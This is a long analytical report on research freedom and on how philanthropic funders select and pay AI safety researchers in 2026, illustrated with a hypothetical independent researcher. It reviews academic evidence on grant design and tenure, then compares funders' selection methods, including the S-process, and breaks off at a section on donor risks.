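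Stern avoided this problem by comparing different offers made to the same person. *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Williams, 2015), describes the data as 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and had more than one offer. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research. When he compared offers across different people, jobs with more of these freedoms appeared to pay more, as in the example. Among offers to the same person, those jobs paid less. This was also true when he left out university offers, so the result does not simply reflect universities paying less than companies.

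Aghion and colleagues estimate that the salary difference between fully directed jobs and freer ones is roughly 20–30%. On that estimate, a biologist offered $100,000 for a fully directed job would have accepted about $70,000 to $80,000 for a freer one.

Sixty-six people is a small sample, and only the question about continuing one's own research comes close to measuring freedom over the agenda. A scientist can be free to publish and still have no say over the topic. Williams points out that young biologists may also accept less pay to publish because papers will help them get better jobs later. If so, some of the 20–30% is an investment in their careers.

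ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports similar evidence from startups, where high-ability graduates earn roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms. People who join startups say they value autonomy highly, but they also value working on cutting-edge technology, and the study does not estimate how much pay they give up for each.

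With a pay difference of this size, the argument for freedom in the model is fairly weak. Freedom can be both better than direction and worth funding only if α*z* is greater than *R*. If directed scientists cost 25% more than free ones, α must be above 0.8, so the saving on salaries justifies freedom only for scientists who would choose the payer's line more than 80% of the time anyway. A donor who hopes to get good research for less money by giving researchers freedom should therefore look for people who already share most of the donor's interests.

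Aghion and colleagues give several answers to the complaint that the difference in pay is small. Stern's data include only people willing to consider both kinds of job, so they miss anyone who would refuse a directed job at any salary and can be hired only by offering freedom. The basic model also leaves out supervisors, whose salaries add to the cost of direction. And if departures from the assigned agenda sometimes open new lines of research, a modest difference in pay can lead companies to pass up a lot of valuable work. The first argument probably applies strongly to people like Ruth, who have already turned down more ordinary careers to work on one question.

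### Howard Hughes investigators

Scientists may value freedom even if it doesn't improve their research. The best-known evidence that it does improve it comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds biomedical research. Its grants are larger and longer than those of the NIH and generally come with fewer constraints. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the publications of scientists funded by the institute with those of comparable NIH-funded scientists.

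The Howard Hughes scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact papers than the comparison group, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. If the institute had only picked better scientists, one would expect more successes without more failures. Riskier research would produce more of both, but so would a well-funded laboratory that published more of everything.

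Azoulay's explanation is as much about how funders respond to failure as about how much choice they give researchers. He told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." This is close to the point about renewal, because a scientist whose next grant depends on meeting short-term targets will avoid projects that might miss them, even if the funder doesn't specify a topic.

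The institute's scientists got more money, more time and more freedom all at once. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, argue that this makes it hard to say which part of the package caused the difference. Money alone might explain some of the change in direction, since they cite research in which drug companies that received a cash windfall became more likely to explore novel treatments. All the scientists in the comparison were elite researchers who had tenure or were clearly on their way to it. The comparison shows that a generous package can go with bolder work among such researchers, which is useful to a funder that could offer the whole package, but it doesn't measure the effect of freedom alone.

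### Larger grants and longer grants

Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham separated the effect of a grant's size from the effect of its length by asking professors about hypothetical grants. They used the national survey that produced Myers's figures on time spent fundraising, with answers from 4,175 American professors across all the main fields. Each professor considered a grant worth between $100,000 and $2 million that would last between two and ten years. Myers and Tham chose the amount and length at random, so differences in the answers could not arise because certain kinds of scientist seek certain kinds of grant.

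The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five. The most common choices were larger versions of ongoing projects (61%) and riskier projects (53%), followed by working faster (36%), projects less related to their current work (33%) and greater accuracy (17%).

Grant size and length made little difference to these choices. Doubling the length lowered the share of professors who chose speed by about 4 percentage points. Doubling the amount lowered it by a little under 2 points and raised the share who chose larger ongoing projects by about the same. Larger grants also seemed to make professors slightly less interested in new directions, but that result does not hold up once Myers and Tham allow for the number of effects they tested. For the changes funders realistically make, 15–30% in size or length, choices shifted by only 1–2 points.

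Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors in general. Doubling a grant's length raised the chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 points more for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face evaluations so soon that a few more years of research money make no difference to them. If they are right, longer grants cannot replace job security, at least while someone other than the funder controls the job.

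In another experiment, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice between a shorter grant of a stated amount and a longer one, and the professor named the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years is worth *A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ), multiplied by a constant for each person, and estimated γ at about 0.77. This makes $782,000 over three and a half years as good as about $725,000 over four and a half, so the extra year is worth about $57,000, or closer to $50,000 without the professors most eager for time.

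Myers and Tham divided the professors into fifths by how strongly their circumstances should make them prefer money. The fifth with the weakest reasons to prefer money would have given up about $71,000 for a year, and the fifth with the strongest reasons about $44,000.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and few of the invited professors completed the survey. Myers and Tham made unusual efforts to check the answers. At universities that publish salaries, the salaries professors reported mostly matched the public ones. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the rewards and reminders to test whether professors who were harder to persuade to take the survey gave different answers about money and time, and found no sign that they did. These checks can't show whether professors would behave as they said they would.

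From 2015, one NIH institute offered grants that were about 30% longer and 10–20% smaller, hoping that scientists would follow new directions as they appeared. Myers and Tham estimate that getting one of these grants instead of a standard one would change a scientist's chance of choosing any given strategy by about one percentage point. They think a grant's form matters more because it affects who applies. Some scientists welcomed having less money in exchange for more stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

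Ruth's ideal would be a small grant that lasts a long time, but very few of these exist, at least in universities. Myers and Tham examined about 222,000 grants at large American research universities from 2000 to 2012. Fewer than 1.5% both lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million.

### What changes after tenure

Tenure comes closer than a long grant to the binding promise in the model. After professors get it, their work becomes more novel, but a smaller share of their papers is highly cited. Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors in their study with several groups of researchers who faced no tenure decision. Some had graduated from the same doctoral programmes in the same years and then moved to Europe or joined American government organisations, such as national laboratories. Others worked at the same universities in non-tenure-track posts. None of these groups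 showed the sudden change in publishing seen in professors around tenure.

Professors tended to publish their most cited paper of the eleven-year period before tenure. In the groups without a tenure decision, the most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence. This suggests that the tenure deadline leads people to produce their strongest work early, which is a point in favour of pressure.

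It is less clear that freedom caused the drop in highly cited papers after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues found that professors' post-tenure papers on new topics were more novel than those that continued old topics, and more likely to be highly cited. If the drop had come from professors taking bigger risks on new topics and mostly failing, the papers on new topics should have done worse. The old topics seem to have been running out. In every discipline, publications on pre-tenure topics rose and then fell, and the fields that kept up their output did so largely by adding new topics.

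This is encouraging for anyone who thinks researchers should be able to change problems. But the comparison covers only the 5,000 or so professors who published on a new topic, and leaves out those who tried one and produced nothing. Novelty also rose gradually, with no obvious jump at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues do not claim that tenure caused it. People may become more adventurous as they gain experience, or as their old subject gets stale.

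### Why the Fast Grants answers look so different

Differences in the questions explain much of the gap between Myers and Tham's small effects and the Fast Grants survey, in which 78% of scientists said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money without constraints. Myers and Tham told every professor that the imaginary money could go to any research project, so a two-year grant was as unrestricted as a ten-year one. The 1–2 points therefore measure the effect of a grant's size and length, and the experiment can't show what removing a restriction would do.

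The Fast Grants question was also about all of a scientist's existing funding, while Myers and Tham added one grant to whatever each professor already had. A laboratory head with three restricted grants still has to do the work they require after receiving an unrestricted one. Freeing the whole budget could well change a lot even if adding one grant changes little.

Even so, Myers and Tham's results are a reason to discount the 78% somewhat. If professors had picked two of the five options at random, they would have chosen each one 40% of the time. In fact, 53% chose riskier projects, but only 33% chose projects less related to their current work, and the most popular answer was to expand something already under way. These professors had just been offered up to $2 million to spend on anything they liked. If restrictions were keeping most of them from a very different programme, more of them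 would probably have used the money to start it. Many of the Fast Grants scientists who answered "a lot" may have meant that they would pursue a more ambitious version of the same research.

A better test would give researchers equal funding for the same length of time, restrict a randomly chosen half of the grants, and track what everyone did. Myers and Tham considered experimenting with real grants but found it far too expensive for their questions, because the typical grant at the universities they studied was $300,000.

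### From professors to AI safety researchers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from biologists and American professors, whose circumstances differ from Ruth's in ways that affect the conclusions. A professor still has a salary when a grant ends. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey earned about $157,000 on average, of which only about $25,000 came from grants and other uncertain sources. To them an extra year means more time to spend research money. To an independent researcher it may mean another year of rent, which is a reason to expect Ruth to pay more than $50,000 for it. But Myers and Tham predict that people who are averse to risk or find it hard to raise money will care more about time, and that people who draw their own pay from grants will care more about money. Ruth probably fits all three descriptions, so their theory gives a mixed answer.

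The finding that longer grants encourage only tenured professors to take risks may not apply to Ruth either. An untenured professor with a ten-year grant still faces a tenure vote on the original date. Ruth has no such vote, so a longer grant would delay when she next has to impress somebody, and might give her some of the security of tenure. But she would have nothing to fall back on when the grant ended, and might spend its last two years producing safe papers. Neither experiment included people in her position.

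Pay is also harder to interpret. A researcher who turns down an AI company to live on a grant may give up computing power, experienced colleagues and company shares as well as salary, and may object morally to the company's work. The difference in income is therefore a poor measure of how much the researcher values freedom. Repeating Stern's method would require several offers to the same AI safety researcher that differed mainly in who chose the problem.

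The model also has no deadline, so a funder loses nothing by letting the early stages take as long as they need. But donors who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years cannot fund a ten-stage line of research, and may reasonably want to direct more of the work, as companies do near the end of a project. Donors who expect to have decades have more reason to let researchers choose their own problems. Two donors who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about how much freedom to give Ruth.

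It would also be hard to find out which of them was right. The studies of Howard Hughes scientists and of tenure measure research partly by citations, and in the model the payer can recognise both the valuable product and the line of work that leads to it. Some technical alignment work can be judged this way, but a paper showing that Ruth's treaty could not last might prevent a serious mistake without attracting many citations. Tripodi and colleagues left the humanities out of their sample, so the evidence on tenure does not cover the philosophers who do much of the research on the long-run future.

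## Which philanthropists pay for AI safety research, and how do they choose?

Philanthropists expect to give roughly $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, for policy work, training and events as well as research. More than half of it will come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The sums below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November. Manifund is one of the smaller funders in its own table, because it runs a website where people post projects and donors pay for them.

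| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Can an individual apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1,000m | To some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60m | $200m | No call open |
| Macroscopic | Its own funds | $30m | $100m | By email, but few get a reply |
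| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No figure | $100m | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m | Only with a fiscal sponsor |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller funders | $0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15m | $40m | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | No call open |
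| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | About $0 | $11m | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a technology investor | No figure | $10m | Yes |
| Manifund | Donors who use its site | $6m | $8m | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations, and money left by the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 | $1.2m | $4m | Yes |

The 2026 column totals $1,852 million, so Coefficient's share is 54%. In 2025 it gave $409 million of the $566 million in the table, or 72%. The field is becoming less dependent on one funder, provided the others spend as much as Manifund expects.

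Some funders may give less than projected. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on an AI company's success, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Manifund based its $250 million estimate for the foundation on the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. If the foundation gives $130 million and Longview gives $60 million, as it did in 2025, the total falls to about $1.59 billion and Coefficient's share rises to 63%.

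Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. The 2026 figure therefore seems sound, although Manifund describes the billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. The 2025 figure is probably too high, because it includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly, while Coefficient puts its own AI total for that year at $351 million. Commitments can also cover several years, as with this year's grant of $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI.

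The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in funding in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29 million of that to AI and the rest to biosecurity, longevity, forecasting and other subjects.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. But even if every dollar from BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also appeared in another row, the total would fall by only $23 million, or just over 1%. Counting by donor raises the concentration slightly. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Together with Coefficient's billion, that makes about 56% of the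 total.

BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund and Beckers's GTR fund are the funders that mainly support individuals and very new projects. Together they expect to give $33 million in 2026, less than 2% of the total, and some of that goes to organisations. Independent researchers can also apply to Lightcone Commons and to some of Coefficient's calls, but they have to compete with established groups.

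### Staff who look for grantees

Funders who expect dangerous AI systems soon have a reason to direct research themselves, and Coefficient has been moving that way. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, describes how staff find grants. They consider proposals people send them, often with some "steering and reshaping". They renew grants to past recipients and encourage the best to grow. They also create new recipients by working out what the field lacks, recruiting someone to found a project that would supply it, and helping that person start quickly.

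Muehlhauser writes that his colleagues have shifted towards creating new projects as they have come to expect powerful AI sooner, because they were getting no good applications for many of the things they wanted to fund. Recruiting founders takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed a request for proposals to free up time for recruiting. He would rather have enough staff to do both.

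Coefficient Giving can decide very quickly once its staff want to fund something. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after first talking to him. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

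Staff time also explains why a funder this large makes few small grants. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Ruth Calder needs $80,000 for a year's work on her treaty question. Reaching $30 million in grants of that size would take 375 grants, or about three every two working days. Coefficient's public database lists 232 grants that make up the $409 million for 2025, an average of nearly $1.8 million each. A grantmaker who spends two days investigating a grant to Ruth may delay another twenty times the size.

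The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned whether the shortage of grantmakers was real. Replying to Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He argued that either this is easy enough for Coefficient to do too, or the fund is doing harm.

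Muehlhauser answered that an organisation could have a funding gap because, for example, it was looking for other donors, was waiting in Coefficient's queue, or had good uses for the money that fell below Coefficient's standard. He also expected new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which take longer than judging applications. He and Alexander were partly discussing different jobs. Alexander's five organisations were already established, and a month may be enough to decide whether one of them deserves more money, but it is probably not enough to work out which organisations ought to exist. Muehlhauser's answer also confirms that staff time, Coefficient's scarcest resource, goes mainly to its own plans for the field.

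Several other large funders rely even more on their staff to find people to fund. Longview designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. Astralis, which concentrates on AI governance and safety capacity in Asia and Europe, takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, accepts proposals by email but does not respond to most of them. Ruth would get money from any of these only if a staff member decided that the durability of treaties was a neglected topic and then found her.

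### Calls for proposals and for founders

A request for proposals is a funder's public call for applications on topics it has chosen, with a deadline and usually a range of grant sizes. Applicants send a proposal or a short expression of interest, and staff or outside reviewers choose among them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to individuals and organisations anywhere until 25 January 2026, and Ruth's treaty would have fitted its subject. By November, Coefficient's two open requests covered training, events and similar support for the field rather than research, although the team running them also took general applications.

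Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, works mainly with academics. In 2026 it issued three requests for proposals for AI safety grants, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems), and safety when many AI systems interact. The third, run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another, for one to two years. The first two closed in May with decisions due in the summer, but Manifund found no announced winners by 1 November.

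Unlike staff searches, a call for proposals is open to people the funder has never heard of. Applicants can choose their method and a particular question within the topic, but the funder chooses the topic before anyone applies. Researchers whose problem falls outside it must either wait for another call or misrepresent the problem to fit.

A call for founders asks for people who will build an organisation. Coefficient Giving published its first, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, in December 2025, explaining that it and other funders received few promising applications for most of the activities they thought desirable. Its examples included policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft. On 9 September 2026 it launched a much larger call, *Project Tailwind*, with a list of initiatives it wanted to fund. Coefficient says it is also using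 talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and approaching possible founders directly.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its selection process. People first submit an idea. Software removes ideas that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, and any it classifies as AI-written. Staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal covering their track record, abilities and plans, and may take the strongest straight to a short pitch meeting. They aim to decide quickly after that, but do not promise everyone a reply.

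Project Tailwind makes grants at three levels. An early grant of $200,000 to $2 million pays for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. A second-level grant of $2 million to $20 million pays for launching an organisation over 18 to 36 months. The largest grants can exceed $200 million. Someone with an early grant can ask for more after three months if the work is going well.

Ruth could apply to Coefficient, which accepts ideas that are not on its list and can give individuals an early grant before they set up a legal entity. But even the smallest grant is two and a half times what she needs for a year, and Coefficient would expect her to hire people and grow. Project Tailwind suits a researcher who already knows what to build, because a founder with employees would find it harder to drop the treaty question or accept a dull answer.

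### Small grants and regrantors

A regrantor makes grants at their own discretion from a budget provided by a donor. AI safety researchers find regrantors mainly through Manifund. An applicant posts a proposal publicly there, and any regrantor or other donor who likes it can fund it, sometimes within days. The applicant chooses the topic and may need only one person's approval to get funded.

By November 2026, Manifund had distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, an average of roughly $42,000 each. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, also runs the Falcon Fund, which has $500,000 for grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000, and he tries to decide within a week. The fund had made five grants by late September. The speed and independence of this kind of funding depend on a few people having budgets and time to read proposals, and a proposal that none of them notices gets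 no money.

BlueDot makes many more grants, and much smaller ones. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. By November it had made 1,181 Rapid Grants worth $3.5 million in total, an average of just under $3,000 each. That amount could pay for some books and a trip to an archive for Ruth, but not much of her working time.

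BlueDot's Career Transition Grants are closer to a salary. They pay up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and the first 95 averaged about $59,000. The application form takes 45 minutes and decisions take 12 days on average. Coefficient used to run a similar programme and handed it over to BlueDot in September 2026, with a grant to support it. These grants suit someone like Ruth when she leaves mathematics, but they are a less obvious source for her third year, when she will no longer be changing career.

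BlueDot also offers Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for starting a project or organisation. For these grants it does publish a list of projects it wants someone to take on, though by November all ten were in biosecurity.

The Transformative AI Fund typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 for early-stage work, including research by individuals. But it has only one full-time employee, and in November it warned applicants to expect longer waits than the usual six to eight weeks. Beckers's fund says it backs people more than set projects. It asks for a CV and a one- to three-page proposal, and aims to give a first response within 21 days.

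Short forms limit the wasted effort that Myers described in academic grant contests, since nobody spends much more than 15 minutes on a Rapid Grant application. Competition can still be intense. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a $1 million round it hosted, funded 33 of 581 applications. That success rate, under 6%, is about half the Wellcome Trust's in 2020, although easier forms also attract weaker applications.

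Some funders pay after the work is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026. Researchers competing for a prize can use any method, but the funder still chooses the subject, and they need other income until the prize arrives.

### How the S-process works

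The Survival and Flourishing Fund was set up in 2019 to organise Jaan Tallinn's giving. Tallinn, a Skype engineer, also supported MIRI. The fund chooses grants through the S-process, in which several evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm divides the money. The "S" stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders can see how changing their opinions would change the grants.

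A round goes roughly as follows, according to descriptions by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) and in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guidance for 2026:

1. An applicant fills in a form that also requests a Speculation Grant. This is a quick grant from one of about 40 people, known as Speculators, whom Tallinn or an adviser has chosen.
2. A Speculation Grant guarantees the applicant a place in the round. An evaluator can add an application that has not received one, but this is rare.
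3. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do.
4. The algorithm gives the evaluators turns at spending. At each turn, an evaluator's money goes to whichever applicant that evaluator values most, taking into account what the applicant has already received.
5. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves until the end of the last meeting.
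6. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money they want to entrust to each one, and can adjust the final grants.

Suppose two evaluators, Nadia and Tom, have $300,000 to give away, and Tallinn trusts them equally, so each controls $150,000. Ruth asks for $100,000, and an interpretability lab and a training course ask for $150,000 each. For simplicity, the evaluators spend $50,000 at a time. The table shows how many points of value they assign to each dollar of an applicant's first, second and third $50,000.

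| | Ruth's treaty research | Interpretability lab | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10, 9 | 8, 7, 6 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Tom | 0, 0 | 9, 7, 6 | 8, 7, 6 |
| Average | 5, 4.5 | 8.5, 7, 6 | 7.5, 6.5, 5.5 |

Nadia goes first and gives Ruth $50,000. Tom gives $50,000 to the lab. Nadia then gives Ruth a second $50,000, which she values at 9, more than anything else available. Tom gives $50,000 to the course, because he values its first $50,000 at 8 and the lab's second at only 7. Ruth now has all she asked for, so Nadia gives her last $50,000 to the lab, and Tom gives his to the course. Each applicant gets $100,000.

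If the evaluators had averaged their scores and funded the six highest-scoring $50,000 blocks, the lab and the course would have received $150,000 each. Ruth would have received nothing, although Nadia thinks Ruth's project is the best of the three. Averaging scores at the NIH can keep a divisive proposal from being funded in the same way.

But Ruth gets money only if Nadia rates her highly enough. If Nadia had valued Ruth's two blocks at 5 and 4, both evaluators would have spent everything on the other applicants. Ruth's grant also depends on how much Tallinn trusts Nadia. If he gave Nadia control of only $50,000 and Tom the other $250,000, Ruth could get no more than $50,000, however highly Nadia rated her.

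### What happened in real rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It also used a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that allocates money according to the average of the evaluators' curves. The simulated evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in recommendations, about 10%, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

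AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received $200,000 from the Freedom track and nothing from the other two tracks or the simulated average. MIRI received $1.56 million from the Freedom track but only $46,000 from the Main track. By contrast, the research organisation FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average. These figures fit the worked example, but they do not show exactly what averaging alone would have done. AI Safety Camp may have received nothing from the simulated average because the Freedom track had already met its needs.

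An evaluator can publicly disown a grant that another evaluator wants, but cannot block it. At least two evaluators publicly disowned a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000.

The curves also let the fund show other donors where additional money would go, which a panel that only votes yes or no could not do. After the 2025 round, the fund simulated how the evaluators would allocate a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) reports that an extra $5 million would have given the AI testing organisation METR another $220,000, and an extra $15 million would have given it $1.21 million.

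Individuals can receive money through the S-process, but they need an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. In 2025 the fund recommended $230,000 for research led by David Lorell and $202,000 for research led by James Payor, both through charities. A grant of either size would cover at least two years of Ruth's work.

Speculation Grants act as both an entrance test and an early payment. Each Speculator has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to grant, and one who wants to fund Ruth could pay her within about a month. If the evaluators later recommend a larger sum, the fund deducts what she has already received. If they recommend a smaller one, she keeps the Speculation Grant. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 from Speculators before the 2025 evaluators recommended only $85,000.

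The round settles these grants by returning money to Speculators' budgets. This gives Speculators some reason to back projects that the evaluators are likely to approve later, so as a group they are a little less adventurous than forty people following their own taste would be.

### Criticism from the evaluators

One of the 2026 evaluators finds the idea attractive but thinks the fund's version of it is bad. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), the evaluator writes that colleagues misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One had given every applicant a curve that reached zero by $1.7 million, implying that no organisation could use more than that, and changed some of the curves after an argument. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the curves made more sense in context, but agreed with the post overall.

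The evaluators were told to expect 30 hours of work. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Even with no time spent on skimming, meetings or software problems, 30 hours would allow 36 minutes for each of those 50. The critic read no application in full, so Ruth might have written an excellent twenty-page case for studying old treaties and had it judged from an AI summary.

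Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in the process four times, calls the specific criticisms valid in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* but still views the process positively. He reports spending up to several times the official 30 hours and still feeling short of time, even though he already knew many of the applicants. Lack of time probably favours applicants whom evaluators already know, since evaluators can form an opinion of them without reading much. The critic also complains that applicants wait five months for a decision and that nobody at the fund follows an applicant from year to year.

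An evaluator's enthusiasm no longer guarantees a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp can refuse to facilitate one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026). Their opinions do not bind the company, but it declined some applications that evaluators had recommended. The fund's selection process protects many divisive projects that averaging evaluators' views would have ruled out, so someone else has to decide which are dangerous.

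### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched another version of the S-process that any large donor can join. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), explains how funders share costs. Each funder lists what they would pay for, in order of priority, and can include evaluators as well as projects. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two funders with equal budgets want to give a project $100,000 and $150,000, each pays $50,000 towards the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

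This reduces the common problem of donors waiting for one another to pay. It also means that a funder who likes Ruth's work need not worry about paying the full cost of something others would have helped fund.

Habryka changed several things that make the older process hard for individuals. Ruth would not need a Speculation Grant to be considered on equal terms, and if her work counts as charitable, Lightcone would provide the fiscal sponsorship. The form has four required sections. Evaluators need not look at every application and may stick to subjects they know, so a specialist in international agreements could spend the whole time on proposals like hers. But if no evaluator covers her subject, perhaps nobody will read her proposal closely. Funders and evaluators cannot block each other's grants through the platform, although Habryka may refuse to process a payment.

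Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. On a first round of $45 million, the fees could total $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators, though large funders pay lower fees. The fee might persuade good people to spend more than 30 hours on the job. It also rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, and funders may more easily trust someone who recommends familiar names.

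Funders can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its Speculators. If a Speculator grants a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round awards to that project goes back into the Speculator's budget.

It is too early to judge the results. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and decisions were due around 23 October. By 1 November, Manifund could not find a list of recipients, although one applicant, the prediction site Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

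### What each method favours

The funders that account for about 92% of expected giving in 2026 mostly look for grantees themselves or specify the research topics. They are Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences. The two funders that use the S-process account for 6%, and the four that mainly serve individuals and new projects account for the remaining 2%. An unusual idea can still appeal to a grantmaker at Coefficient, but it has to compete with work the grantmaker already wants.

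That may be a reasonable way to spend a billion dollars. If the field badly needs independent auditors of AI companies, waiting for someone to propose one could take years, and Coefficient's staff think the field doesn't have that long. But the staff may share a mistaken view of what the field needs. Because Coefficient provides more than half the money, its omissions matter more than any regrantor's, and the people best placed to point them out may be hoping for its next grant.

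Nearly every method favours people who are already known. Staff searches and paid referrals do so most openly, since scouts can only recommend people they have heard of. The S-process does so less directly, because the funder or organisers choose the Speculators and evaluators, often from people with long experience of the field. Reputation is useful evidence when the work is hard to judge, and a Fields medallist is a safer choice than an unknown mathematician. But relying on reputation does little for a newcomer with a good question. Requests for proposals and BlueDot's short forms are probably the easiest ways for someone without contacts to get funding, though requests for proposals restrict the topic and BlueDot usually pays very little.

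Unusual ideas are most likely to get funded where one person can approve a grant, as with regrantors, Speculators and evaluators in the S-process. Mowshowitz expects that new donors will, by default, put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" and miss small and strange opportunities. As an evaluator at Lightcone Commons, he has an interest in the alternative, but the record partly supports him. Habryka notes that Tallinn's giving has included longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. This variety doesn't prove that the grants did more good. Testing that would require following the projects that a cautious panel would have rejected and comparing them with the ones it would have funded instead.

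How funders choose could determine which problem Ruth works on. She might raise $50,000 or $100,000 for her treaty question if she finds one enthusiastic person with a budget. But Muehlhauser gives technology for verifying agreements about AI as an example of a project that Coefficient wants someone to start. If she proposed an organisation to work on chip inspection, she could apply for at least $200,000 from Project Tailwind, and perhaps for millions later. She would have to choose before doing the research that might show which problem matters more.

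## What conditions and risks come with philanthropic money?

Suppose an enthusiastic funder gives Ruth Calder $80,000 for her treaty question. The money may still stop, and in rare cases she may have to pay it back. Donors may also influence what she studies or feels able to publish. They have withdrawn money several times since 2022, usually explaining why in public. Their influence on research is harder to establish than these withdrawals, and it matters more now that people who own shares in AI companies are preparing to give away very large sums.

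### A bankrupt donor

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. It planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

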